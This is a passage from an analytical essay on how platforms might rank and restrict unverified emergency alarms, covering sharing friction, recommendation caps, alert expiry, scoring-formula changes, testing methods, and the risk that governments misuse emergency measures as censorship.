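An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads after seeing a temperature forecast and a decision aid's advice. More false alarms made participants less willing to follow the advice, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included* reports that the effect was moderate. Advice worked better when it came with a probability.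 The 354 participants made these decisions in a laboratory, where a mistake could not hurt them.

These studies suggest that a cry wolf effect exists but is probably modest. They all concern warnings from a recognised source, whereas alarms on a feed come from many people. A user might lose trust in the person who posted a false alarm, in the platform, or in warnings generally, and the tornado studies cannot show which. Withholding alarms may also damage trust if one turns out to be true.

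A platform can include the effect by adding it to H. Suppose each false alarm makes a person in the valley 1 percentage point less likely to act on one later true warning worth 50 units. That adds 0.5 to H and raises the threshold from 2 to 2.9 percent, so the platform should still recommend the 5 percent alarm in the valley. The decision would change only if each false alarm made the person more than about 3.3 percentage points less likely to act.

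## Choosing and testing changes to the feed

After a platform decides who should see an unverified alarm, it has to change the feed to carry out that decision. It can slow sharing, cap recommendations, sort alerts by time, reserve space for official statements and local news, or change the scoring formula. Platforms tried several of these changes during the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic, and researchers have simulated others. Most of the evidence concerns political news, so it is a better guide to how a change affects sharing in general than to how it affects an emergency warning, such as one about a dam.

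### Friction on sharing

Friction is a small obstacle to sharing, such as a prompt, a delay or a limit on forwarding. It gives people a moment to reconsider, and many share without much thought. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts and found that people had not clicked about 75 percent of the links they forwarded. Many alarms have no link to click, so a prompt could instead show how old the post is and that no official source has confirmed it.

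Around the 2020 election, Twitter showed users who went to retweet a post a prompt encouraging them to add a comment, which turned the retweet into a quote tweet. According to Twitter (2020), retweets fell by 23 percent, quote tweets rose by 26 percent, and the two together fell by 20 percent. For these figures to be consistent, quote tweets must have made up about 6 percent of the total before the change, so Twitter lost roughly 14 retweets for every quote tweet it gained. The prompt mostly made people share less, and 45 percent of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. Twitter dropped the prompt in December 2020.

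A 20 percent cut can have a larger effect on an alarm that is still growing. In the earlier example, each group of viewers was 1.3 times as large as the one before, and about 12,800 people saw the post within an hour. If friction cut that multiplier by 20 percent, to 1.04, about 6,600 people would see it. But a true warning that drew the same reactions would lose just as many viewers. Twitter did not report whether its prompt affected false posts more than true ones.

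Twitter also turned off retweets for some posts. According to the Election Integrity Partnership's *Examining Twitter’s policy against election-related misinformation in action*, this abruptly stopped one of Donald Trump's tweets from spreading by retweet. Milder measures were less dependable. Researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that Trump's tweets with them spread further than his tweets with none, perhaps because Twitter had acted on the ones that were already attracting the most attention. A complete block is too strong for an unchecked alarm, because neighbours could not pass the alarm on if it were true.

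WhatsApp has no ranked feed of private messages, but people use it to warn their relatives, and it limits forwarding. In January 2019, after a six-month test, it set a worldwide limit of five chats at a time. WhatsApp later said in a blog post that its limits had cut all forwarding by 25 percent. In April 2020 it restricted messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time. Such messages fell by 70 percent, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). The Star's *WhatsApp limits how many chat groups messages can be forwarded to* (2022) reported a further restriction on forwarding to groups.

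Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated how an image would spread through public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They concluded that limiting forwarding to five chats at a time could delay the spread by up to a hundred times compared with a limit of 256. But when they used the timing of real images from the Indian groups, the simulated image still reached 60 percent of users there within 200 minutes. A limit of five might therefore do a lot against a scare that lasts an hour, but much less against one that lasts all day, such as a rumour about a dam.

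People can also get round forwarding limits. *Don’t Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 political WhatsApp groups in Brazil. WhatsApp had flagged some content as forwarded many times, but 59 percent of the duplicates of that content lacked the flag. If unflagged copies, screenshots and retyped versions of an alarm multiply after a platform adds friction, the friction probably isn't working.

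During the 2020 election, Facebook tested a much stronger measure, removing all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly selected users for three months. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but also knew less about the news. Removing every reshare in an emergency would probably take away useful information too. Facebook did not adopt the change for everyone.

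A prompt that takes a few seconds is a sensible starting point for an emergency mode. A resident who wants to warn twelve relatives in separate chats can tolerate that delay, but a one-chat limit would make her forward the message twelve times. The platform could also skip the prompt for people who share within the danger area.

### A cap on fast-rising posts

A cap stops the ranker from recommending a fast-rising post more widely until somebody has reviewed it, though the poster's followers can still see it. Supporters often call this a circuit breaker, after the stock exchange rules that halt trading when prices plunge. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* proposes applying the cap when interactions with a post are multiplying very fast, and lifting it if reviewers find no breach of the rules or risk to the public.

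Facebook was using a system of this kind by October 2020. It was meant to address a problem seen during that year's wildfires in the western United States, when false stories that leftists were starting the fires led to nuisance calls that wasted the time of sheriffs' offices and firefighters. Fact-checkers usually took days to respond to such stories (Fortune, 2020).

The system's record was mixed. It caught a New York Post story about a laptop supposedly belonging to Hunter Biden before the link could go viral, according to New Public's *Stopping viral toxicity before it starts*. News organisations later authenticated some of the laptop's emails, so the story's speed was a poor indicator of whether it was false. In August 2021 a man who threatened to set off a bomb outside the US Capitol streamed live on Facebook for five hours before moderators ended the broadcast. It is unclear whether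 Meta still uses the system.

TikTok's rule against recommending unverified reports of an emergency does not depend on speed. According to TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation*, the company may also label such posts "unverified". ConductAtlas, which tracks platforms' rules, recorded in August 2026 that TikTok still had a category of posts that it leaves up but does not recommend.

Twitter's 2020 trials suggest that the effect of a cap depends on which recommendations it removes. The company stopped using likes and follows by the people a user followed as a reason to recommend strangers' tweets. It found no statistically significant change in the amount of misinformation and reversed the decision. Such recommendations may have been a small part of the feed, whereas about half of the posts considered for X's For You feed now come from sources the user has not chosen. Twitter also required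 its staff to add context to a trending topic before it could appear in the "For You" list of trends. User reports fell significantly, but staff could approve only a limited number of topics, and Twitter dropped the requirement.

A platform should apply the cap to each claim rather than each post. If it allows 1,000 recommended views per post before review, 200 posts about the same gunman could still get 200,000 views between them. Reviewing claims also saves time. If a scare produces 300 fast-rising posts and each takes three minutes to review, ten reviewers need an hour and a half to get through them, which is longer than the Oxford Street alarm lasted.

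Slow review has made other measures nearly useless. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined Facebook's response to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook began removing older posts on 12 January, when people had almost stopped engaging with them, so the 1,416 removals made hardly any difference.

Reviewers can establish within ten minutes what danger an alarm describes and where, but usually not whether it is true. They can then apply the threshold rule for people in different places. If nobody has reviewed a claim within ten minutes, the platform could release it to people in the danger area and keep the cap elsewhere. Otherwise a shortage of reviewers would delay warnings most when many emergencies happen at once. The signs of failure are a growing queue and long waits for true warnings.

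A cap on recommendations may also have little effect if a false alarm spreads mostly through users' shares. Facebook researchers note in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* that users can share a post so widely that reducing its distribution does not always stop it. A platform can test for this by checking whether most new viewers of a capped alarm come from shares.

### Time order and expiry for alerts

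Engagement ranking can leave an alarm above the all-clear that cancels it. To prevent this, a platform could show alerts about the affected area newest first and stop recommending each one when it goes out of date. It could leave the rest of the feed unchanged, since users do not need unrelated posts in time order.

Facebook and X still offer time-ordered feeds, but users have to choose them. During the 2020 election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users one by default. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that this did not significantly change their political knowledge or polarization. The time-ordered feeds also contained more content from untrustworthy sources, so time order does not filter out falsehoods. The main reason to use time order here is to help people learn sooner that an emergency is over, which the trial did not test.

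Pure time order can also bury a warning. If the accounts someone follows post 200 times an hour, a warning drops below thirtieth place in nine minutes. Accounts that repeat themselves will also keep returning to the top. It would be better to keep one place near the top for each danger and fill it with the latest statement from each source. In the Oxford Street case, the Metropolitan Police's 17:42 tweet about finding no trace of shots or casualties would then have replaced their 17:16 tweet about responding as if to terrorism.

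Official alerts often contain the information a platform needs to do this. The Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for public warnings, has fields for an expiry time and for the earlier message that an update or cancellation replaces. Ordinary posts have neither, so the platform must choose an expiry time. Thirty minutes may suit a report of gunfire, but a report of a crack in a dam should last until somebody has inspected the dam, because the person who saw the crack may lose their phone signal and be unable to renew the warning.

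The platform can check whether expiry is working by counting the people who see an alarm after its all-clear and the people who see the alarm but never the all-clear. A rise in identical reposts would suggest that people are working around the time limit.

### A fixed place for official and local news

A platform can also reserve a place at the top of the feed for statements from the emergency services and reports from local journalists, much as YouTube still does with its news panels. This doesn't hold back anybody's post, and it counters the ranker's usual tendency to show little news. News was a small part of the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues captured on X. Facebook has also made news less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

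Little published evidence shows how putting notices in a fixed place in the feed affects false alarms. In 2020 Twitter put reminders in American users' timelines and search results that election results might be late and that voting by mail was safe. People saw the reminders 389 million times, but Twitter did not report whether people believed fewer rumours as a result.

The emergency services often have little to announce at first, so the platform has to decide what to show in the meantime. An empty panel is useless, and a vague statement may frighten people more. On Oxford Street, the first police tweet mentioned only an incident at the station. A more useful panel would state what the police have checked, what they have not, and when they last updated the information. If the alarm concerns a dam, the panel could show the operator's latest reading and the evacuation route.

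The platform should agree in advance which organisations can post in the panel. For most dangers the list will be short, with members such as the fire service, the operator of the dam and the local newspaper. Each organisation needs a way to correct a mistake at once. During Hawaii's false missile alert, such a panel would have repeated the mistaken warning, but it could also have shown the agency's 8:20 correction to many people who had to wait for the phone message at 8:45.

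The greatest danger to true warnings is false reassurance. A fixed panel for official statements would have shown the Chilean navy's mistaken all-clear in 2010 to more people. The platform should therefore keep eyewitness reports visible below the panel and alert its staff when new first-hand reports contradict an official all-clear. A panel that still shows the first statement an hour later is also a bad sign.

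### Changing the scoring formula

Li and Gao's study of a changed formula is the most thorough. They argue that X's formula is flawed because it uses a weighted sum, in which enough predicted likes and reposts can make up for a lack of predicted replies. They treat likes and reposts as instant reactions, because each takes one click, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones, because the user has to write something.

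Li and Gao could not experiment on X, so they built a simulation. They trained a ranker like X's on tweets about the 2024 US election to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. The simulation combines these predictions into a score and exposes each tweet in proportion to its score, with a median-scoring tweet getting about 101 exposures. It then draws a random number of reactions over 24 hours. Li and Gao adjusted the simulation until its reply counts resembled those of real tweets. They also checked its exposure of tweets linking to low-credibility sites, which received 22.1 percent of simulated exposure, close to their 20.6 percent share of real impressions.

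They then took 2,500 tweets with low-credibility links and 2,500 with high-credibility links, and ran the simulation 100 times under each scoring rule. They kept everything else the same, so any difference came from the rule.

Changing the weights alone did little good. Halving the reply weight slightly helped low-credibility tweets. Li and Gao also tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3 percent of them helped low-credibility tweets relative to other tweets. X's August 2026 weights made no significant difference. But the best set that kept tweets in roughly X's original order (a rank correlation of at least 0.90) achieved 64 percent of the effect of Li and Gao's own solution, while the best with a correlation of at least 0.95 achieved only 24.3 percent.

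Their solution is a gate that lowers the score of a post unlikely to draw replies or quotes:

S = A × σ((R − θ) / s)

Here A is the ordinary weighted sum, and R is the part of it that comes from predicted replies and quotes. θ (theta) is the threshold for R, and s sets how sharply the gate opens. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a post keeps half its score when R equals θ and nearly all of it when R is far above θ.

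| Effect of the gate | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.0 | θ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-credibility share of exposure | −2.9% | −5.0% | −8.1% |
| High-credibility share of exposure | +2.3% | +3.9% | +6.4% |
| Expected engagement per exposure | +9.4% | +17.4% | +37.4% |
| Top fifth of tweets that stayed there | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |

The changes in the table are relative to each group's starting exposure. At a threshold of 1.0, the loss for low-credibility tweets balances the gain for the others only if low-credibility tweets started with about 44 percent of the exposure, so the gate reduced their share to about 42 percent. Low-credibility tweets were already getting less exposure than the others, so the gate widened the gap, although Li and Gao describe it as narrowing one.

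The direction of the result held in all 46 variations of the simulation that Li and Gao tried, including different rankers and different ways of dividing reactions into instant and thoughtful. Two other formulas based on the same idea also worked, though less well. But the simulated ranker used only 18 features and did not learn from the feeds it produced, so nobody knows how large the effect would be on X, which still uses a weighted sum.

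### Why the gate would not suit alarms

Li and Gao say that their gate does not detect false claims. They had a language model rate 400 tweets, and the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. They also found 851 tweets with Community Notes, 805 of them marked as misleading. The tweets with notes depended less on instant reactions than similar tweets without them, so the gate would also move them down slightly less.

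The tweets are also from an election rather than an emergency. Only 2.2 percent of them have credibility labels, and those labels depend on links, which eyewitness posts usually lack. The simulation therefore cannot show whether the gate would hold back more false alarms than true warnings.

Alarms also tend to draw many replies, so the gate would let them through. In the earlier worked example, the alarm had a 3 percent chance of drawing a reply and the police denial 0.5 percent. With the 2023 weights, R is 0.405 for the alarm and 0.0675 for the denial. Suppose θ is 0.2 and s is 0.1. The gate then multiplies the alarm's score by 0.89 and the denial's by 0.21, so the alarm scores about 16 times as high as the denial instead of 3.9 times. Other settings change the size of this effect, but the gate always favours the post with more predicted replies and quotes.

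For alarms, the opposite change looks more promising. If the platform gave predicted replies no weight, the alarm and the denial in the example would both score 0.05. Other adjustments, such as the discount for accounts the viewer does not follow, could then put the denial first. The change would also weaken true warnings, so the platform should make it only for people outside the danger area. However, lowering the reply weight slightly helped unreliable sources in Li and Gao's simulation.

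Li and Gao found one addition to the gate that helped, a simple text classifier trained on the 400 rated tweets. At a low weight, the classifier moved misleading tweets further down while keeping most of the gate's effect on tweets that depended on instant reactions. At full weight, it reversed that effect. An emergency version would need training on alarms, and a classifier that uses only the text could not distinguish a true dam warning from a false one with the same wording.

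Changing the formula can also create new incentives. Under the gate, people could help an alarm spread by writing "reply if you heard it too". If the platform stopped counting replies, they might ask for likes instead. The platform should also check whether posts by eyewitnesses with few followers get too few predicted reactions to appear in anyone's feed.

### Whether replies show reflection or quarrelling

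Li and Gao see a reply as a sign that someone has stopped to think, which would be a reason for platforms to give replies more weight. Amnesty International argues that X's emphasis on replies rewards provocation, since a post can gain reach by starting a quarrel. That would be a reason to give replies less weight.

Li and Gao have some evidence for their view. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 46.4 percent of all replies, reposts and quotes on high-credibility tweets and 33.0 percent on low-credibility ones. Longer tweets and tweets by well-known authors also drew relatively more replies. But this doesn't show whether the replies were thoughtful, and neither does the effort of writing them, since insults also take more effort than clicking a button.

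Their findings about Community Notes fit Amnesty's view better. People seem to have replied relatively often to misleading tweets, quite possibly to argue with them. The complaint about "ragebait" from X's former head of product also fits that view.

In an emergency, people often reply to ask where the danger is, report what they can hear, or tell a friend to get out. These replies are neither reflection nor quarrelling. A platform could settle part of the dispute about replies by sorting the early ones to past alarms into questions, first-hand reports, denials and abuse, then checking which kinds were more common under true warnings than false ones. It might find that three first-hand reports from different streets help identify a true warning, while 300 questions do not. In that case, it should use the content of the replies as evidence and ignore their number.

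### Combining the changes

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) simulated several changes using 10.5 million tweets from the 2020 US election, drawn from 454 bursts of interest in false or misleading stories. In the model, the number of posts in each five-minute period depends on how many followers the earlier posters had, and interest fades over time.

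| Simulated change | Reduction in posts about the stories |
|---|---|
| Removing all posts about each story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Removing all posts about each story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cutting each story's "virality" by 10 percent after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that reduce sharing by 10 percent | 26.4% |
| Prompts that reduce sharing by 20 percent | 40.3% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
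| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

The modest combination used prompts that reduced sharing by 10 percent. It cut virality by 10 percent for 5 percent of the content after two hours, and removed a fifth of that content after four hours. It also kept existing account bans and banned large or verified accounts that had helped spread three false stories. Bak-Coleman and colleagues concluded that a combination of moderate measures could achieve what a single measure could achieve only if it were extreme.

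An emergency mode would be unlikely to produce the same result. The cap affected only 5 percent of the content, so unless those stories were unusually large, it could have removed only a few percent of all posts. Most of the reduction must have come from the prompts and the bans. A platform cannot build up a record of three strikes during an hour-long scare, and banning someone for a sincere warning would be unjust.

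The 10 percent cut in virality is also stronger than it seems. In the model, the expected number of posts is exp(α + βv), where v is virality. If α is 0 and βv falls by 10 percent, from 5 to 4.5, the expected number of posts drops from 148 to 90, or by 39 percent, in a single step. So a platform that recommended an alarm to 10 percent fewer people should not expect the alarm to lose 45 percent of its posts.

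Alarms that fade quickly also leave less time to act. If interest in an alarm fades with a time constant of one hour, 39 percent of the exposures have happened after 30 minutes, so removing the alarm completely at that point could prevent only the remaining 61 percent. The model also includes no true stories, so it cannot show how much any of the changes would harm people who need a warning.

The best combination of settings depends on the danger. The settings below are suggestions for a claim that staff think has about a 5 percent chance of being true.

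| Change | Gunfire in a shopping street | A failing dam |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | A short prompt | A short prompt, except for people in the valley |
| Cap on recommendations | Everywhere, until independent witnesses make the claim more credible | Outside the valley only |
| Expiry | 30 minutes | After an inspection |
| Fixed place | Which streets the police have checked | The operator's latest reading and the evacuation route |
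| Scoring | No weight for predicted replies to the alarm | The same, outside the valley only |

The cap is stricter for gunfire because a false alarm can do more harm in a crowded street than in a valley.

### How to test an emergency mode

A platform should test its emergency mode on past emergencies before it uses it in a new one:

1. Collect past false alarms and true warnings by a fixed rule, including those that hardly spread. Keep different dangers separate, because a setting that suits dams may not suit gunfire.
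2. Replay each case minute by minute. Give the system only the posts, locations and official statements that existed at that moment, and remove any label that somebody added later.
3. Run the usual feed and the emergency feed on the same cases. Test each change alone before testing combinations, or it will be impossible to tell which one helped.
4. Estimate how reposts would have changed. The logged reactions came from people using the old feed, so the replay should try several plausible rates of sharing.
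5. Count how many people would have seen each false alarm, and how many would have seen it before the correction.
6. Measure how much later each true warning would have reached people in the danger area, and how many of them it would never have reached.
7. Try the changes that pass in live emergencies, and keep a comparison group on the usual feed. As in an audit of amplification, assign whole communities at random.

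Bak-Coleman and colleagues say the ideal test would have been for Twitter to apply their measures in some places and not others. They considered this impractical for outsiders and unethical before other scientists had examined the work. A platform can run such a test itself, but the ethical problem remains because the emergency feed might delay a warning that saves lives. The platform could start with changes that don't hold back any posts, such as a fixed place for official news, and decide in advance what length of delay would lead it to stop the trial. It should never withhold official evacuation orders from a comparison group.

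The results should always include both the exposure to false alarms and the delay to true warnings, because a mode that recommended nothing would do perfectly on the first measure. The platform should also report the longest delays separately, because an average can hide them. If 90 of 100 true warnings arrive two minutes late and the other ten arrive 40 minutes late, the median delay is two minutes and the mean is just under six, but the ten slow warnings could lead to the most deaths.

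True warnings of rare dangers will be hard to find in large numbers. If a test includes 30 true warnings and none arrives more than ten minutes late, the real rate of such delays could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 300 warnings and no such delays, the upper limit would be about 1 percent. Most platforms will not have 300 cases of failing dams, so they may need to share cases and accept that the test cannot rule out a rare but deadly delay.

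## Keeping emergency ranking from becoming censorship

An emergency mode affects what people learn when they most need information. Governments have often used control over information to hide embarrassing facts, usually while saying they were stopping rumours. Anyone who builds or judges an emergency mode should therefore ask how officials, or the platform's own managers, could misuse it.

### Removing, labelling and declining to recommend

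Meta has had three ways of dealing with misinformation, according to Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*. It can remove a post, reduce its distribution, or add information to it and keep distributing it.

Suppose someone posts that a dam is failing. If the platform removes the post, nobody can read it, including the author's neighbours. If the platform labels it, people see the same post with a note that, for example, the dam's operator has not confirmed the report. If the platform declines to recommend it, the author's followers can still read and share it and anyone can search for it, but the ranker does not show it to people who don't follow the author. Meta has reduced the distribution of posts that outside fact-checkers rated false. An emergency mode would do the same to posts that nobody has checked, so it is bound to limit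 some true ones.

There is a strong case that declining to recommend a post is also censorship. The author usually can't tell that it has happened, and so can't appeal, because the post looks normal and a low view count may only mean that few people were interested. Officials may also find it easier to request than removal, since journalists are much more likely to notice a missing post than one that reaches fewer people.

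When an account has few followers, no longer recommending its posts to strangers can be close to removing them. If an eyewitness has 50 followers and the ranker would have shown her post to 20,000 strangers, she loses more than 99 percent of her audience. A celebrity with a million followers who lost 20,000 strangers would lose about 2 percent.

Defenders of ranking reply that every ranked feed already chooses whom to amplify, and that nobody has a right to be recommended to strangers. X's 2025 code evaluated about 1,700 posts for each feed, and it would be odd to say that X had censored everyone whose posts it left out.

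Not every reason for leaving a post out is justified. A newspaper that rejects a letter because it is dull is editing, but if it rejects the letter because a minister has threatened to close the paper, it is helping to censor the writer, even though the printed page looks the same. Whether a ranking decision amounts to censorship depends largely on who asked for it and why, which outsiders can't see unless the platform tells them.

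### How governments have used emergencies

*Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) reports that internet shutdowns broke the previous year's record in 2025 and that authorities increasingly treat them as a standard response to political tension. In the cases below, governments mostly blocked whole services or arrested people, which is far more drastic than changing a feed, but the cases still show how officials use the words "rumour" and "disinformation" in an emergency.

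Two earthquakes devastated southern Turkey on 6 February 2023. Two days later, Twitter became almost unusable. OONI's *Turkey*, based on volunteers' tests of their own connections, found that the time needed to set up a secure connection to Twitter on one network rose from about a tenth of a second to more than three seconds. Connections to Facebook did not slow down, so earthquake damage was an unlikely explanation. The restriction lasted about ten hours according to *Bandwidth Throttling Practices*, by the Turkish free-expression association İFÖD, and just over eleven according to Verfassungsblog's *Shutting Down the Internet to Shut Down Criticism* (2023).

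The restriction affected true and false posts on Twitter alike. Many people under the rubble had been tweeting their locations, as Bianet's *Türkiye detains 138 people over social media posts about earthquakes* reports, and volunteers were using the site to organise rescues. ARTICLE 19's *Turkey* points out that the restriction came within the first 72 hours, when a quick response could still save lives.

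People had also complained that help was slow or had not come. A government "disinformation bulletin" listed as false the claim that no search and rescue teams were working in the affected areas. The claim was literally false, because teams were working there, but many of the complaints behind it were well founded, and President Erdoğan himself acknowledged problems with the response. The authorities detained at least 257 people for criticising the response, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Türkiye 2023*.

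Twitter access returned in Turkey after officials met the company to remind it of its "obligations" on removing content and fighting disinformation, according to a monitoring group quoted in The New Arab's *Twitter back online in Turkey after block* (2023). Whatever its original purpose, the block gave the government leverage over what Twitter would remove.

In March 2025 the authorities used the same power when there was no disaster. They slowed X, WhatsApp, Signal and other services in Istanbul for about 42 hours after police detained the city's opposition mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, even though the news of his detention was true.

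Suicide bombers killed 258 people at churches and hotels in Sri Lanka on Easter Sunday 2019. The government blocked Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp for nine days. The New Arab's *Fake news rampant after Sri Lanka attacks despite social media ban* lists Twitter among the blocked services, but Coda Story's *In the aftermath of Easter Sunday’s attacks, researchers criticize Sri Lanka’s block* reported at the time that Twitter was still available. The government blamed false news reports for the block and said it would last until investigations were over, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

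Many posts were false. Some people shared photographs of coffins from the country's civil war as pictures of the new victims, and someone posing as an army brigadier accused India of the attacks. A researcher in Colombo saw a significant increase in false reports despite the block, which people got round with software that hid their location. False reports would probably have increased after such an attack anyway, so his observation does not show that the block made them worse. But the block did cut off true and urgent messages. An engineer in Sydney could not reach his sister in Colombo because he only called her on WhatsApp and had forgotten her landline number.

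On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, China, warned colleagues on WeChat about a SARS-like illness linked to a local seafood market. On 3 January 2020, he signed a police letter of reprimand that called his message illegal. He died of COVID-19 on 7 February. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) describes the official investigation, which found the letter improper and urged the police to revoke it.

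Li was right about the danger. Quartz reported that the police had also accused eight people of spreading rumours about the outbreak, and later said they had summoned them for calling the illness SARS. The virus was a new relative of the one that causes SARS. In a commentary published by China's top court and quoted in the South China Morning Post, a judge wrote that it might have been fortunate if the public had believed the "rumour" and started wearing masks. A warning that misnames a danger can still save lives, so a rule against every inaccurate statement would suppress some of the most useful warnings.

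After Tanzania's election in October 2025, security forces killed protesters during a five-day internet shutdown. Shortly before the shutdown ended, the police sent people a text message saying it was a crime to share images that "cause panic", according to Citizen Digital's *Tanzanian police warn against sharing images following deadly election protests*. At least some of the images were real, as the BBC and CNN verified footage of bodies in the streets and outside a hospital (CPJ, 2025).

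Iran fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026) reports that Gulf authorities arrested more than 1,000 people in the crackdown that followed, many of them for filming or sharing footage of the attacks. The material included both real and fabricated footage. A journalist in Kuwait spent 52 days in detention for reposting images that international news organisations had already published.

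The governments also pressured platforms. The United Arab Emirates asked Meta to restrict 18 Facebook and Instagram accounts that reported on the conflict and security. Meta concluded that the content did not break its rules, but restricted access anyway. Governments can have a reason to restrict some wartime footage, since pictures of where a missile landed may help the attacker aim the next one. That reason would not justify a law like the UAE's, which makes it a crime to publish content that contradicts official statements, according to SMEX's *Criminalizing Truth* (2026).

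### Necessity and proportionality

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to seek, receive and share information. A government may restrict that right only if the law defines the restriction precisely, the restriction is necessary for a legitimate aim such as public safety, and the harm it does is proportionate to that aim. Amnesty International accepts that governments may suspend certain rights during an armed conflict, but says that any suspension must be strictly necessary and proportionate.

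A restriction is necessary only if nothing milder would work. If a prompt before sharing would slow a rumour about a dam enough, a government could not justify ordering the platform to remove every post that mentions the rumour. A necessary restriction must also be proportionate. Blocking all of Twitter might be the only certain way to stop the rumour there, but it would also silence everyone using it to call for help.

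These rules bind governments. Platforms have weaker obligations, mainly under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, companies should respect human rights and assess how their products affect those rights. A platform can still use the tests to judge its own emergency mode.

France blocked TikTok in 2024 during unrest in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, annulled the decision on 1 April 2025. Alexandersson (2026) explains in *Frankrike förberedde att släcka sociala medier* that the court accepted that a government may block a social network in exceptional circumstances if the block is absolutely necessary, milder measures are unavailable and there is a strict time limit. The court thought an initial block could have been justified, but the government had set no end date.

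In October 2026 the French prime minister reportedly asked telecom companies to prepare to block TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and X during a weekend of protests. Anadolu Agency's *France reportedly asked telecom operators to prepare for social media restrictions* (2026) says that the government wanted to limit any block to mobile phones in particular areas. The block would also have lasted at most 12 hours, according to Alexandersson, so the plan met the court's main objection to the earlier block. But the government wanted to instruct each company individually, without publishing a decision in the official journal. The companies demanded a formal decision, and the block never happened.

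### American law on official pressure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, so a platform is generally free to choose what it recommends. It is harder to tell whether officials who contact a platform are giving it information or coercing it.

Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the federal government in 2022, claiming that officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the harm they alleged, so they could not keep a court order against it. The Court did not decide whether the pressure had been lawful.

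The two sides settled the lawsuit in March 2026, in an agreement that a court can enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening to punish platforms unless the platforms suppress or reduce lawful posts, "including through altering their algorithms". The agencies may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they do not attach a threat.

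The reference to algorithms matters because it treats pressure to reduce a post's reach the same as pressure to remove it. The settlement is otherwise narrow. It lasts ten years, covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five named platforms, and does not apply to local police or to TikTok. Before going to court over a breach, the plaintiffs must give the agency at least 15 business days to fix it, and the court can then order only the withdrawal of the offending statements. By then, a false alarm and most true warnings would be long over. One critic called the government's concessions "decorative", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

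That May, the government settled *Berenson v. Biden*, another lawsuit over alleged pressure on platforms (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Neither settlement gives other users a general rule about how much officials may pressure platforms in an emergency.

### Ofcom's assessment of its own measures

Ofcom concluded that its crisis measures for British platforms would have no direct negative effect on freedom of expression. It reasoned that it was asking platforms to prepare for a crisis but not telling them how to moderate posts. The measures also give neither Ofcom nor the government the power to declare a crisis, which several respondents to the consultation had feared. Platforms should take account of a notice that Ofcom issues at a minister's direction, but the notice does not settle whether there is a crisis.

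Ofcom accepted that a platform might put speed before accuracy and remove more posts by mistake, possibly including political speech, religious expression and journalism. It considered this higher risk "likely to be proportionate" because crises are rare and illegal content can do serious harm during them. It added that removing threats and hatred might make other people more willing to speak. *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes* (Antoniou, 2026) describes the measures as preparation rather than intervention by the regulator.

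The argument is reasonable for a threat to burn down a hotel, but it depends on crises staying rare. Each platform decides when a crisis has begun. The assessment also includes no limit on how many extra mistakes are acceptable, and because platforms don't have to publish their reviews of a crisis, outsiders may never learn how many mistakes were made.

An emergency mode for false alarms will mostly affect legal posts, so the public interest in removing illegal content can't justify it. The case for it requires evidence that holding back lawful posts prevents enough harm, and that a milder change to the feed would not have done so.

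### Testing the safeguards against these cases

If a platform's rules depend on how fast a claim spreads and how far users are from the reported danger, the platform does not have to decide which claims are false or whose side they help. For instance, it could stop recommending any fast-spreading claim of danger to people more than 50 kilometres from the reported location. Under that rule, it would not have needed Turkey's disinformation bulletin, and complaints about absent rescue teams would have kept circulating in the earthquake zone.

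Such rules protect people less well if somebody can choose when to apply them. An emergency mode in Istanbul in March 2025 would have treated all claims of danger alike, but many would have come from protesters describing what the police were doing. A rule isn't neutral if it applies only during opposition protests, so the platform should set the threshold for emergency mode beforehand and use it for government rallies too.

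Officials should be able to send the platform evidence, but not decide what counts as false. Under this rule, the Wuhan police could have told a platform that the illness was not SARS, and its staff could have weighed that against doctors' reports. The police could not have ordered it to treat the whole warning as a rumour. The rule also helps when officials are honestly mistaken, as in Hawaii.

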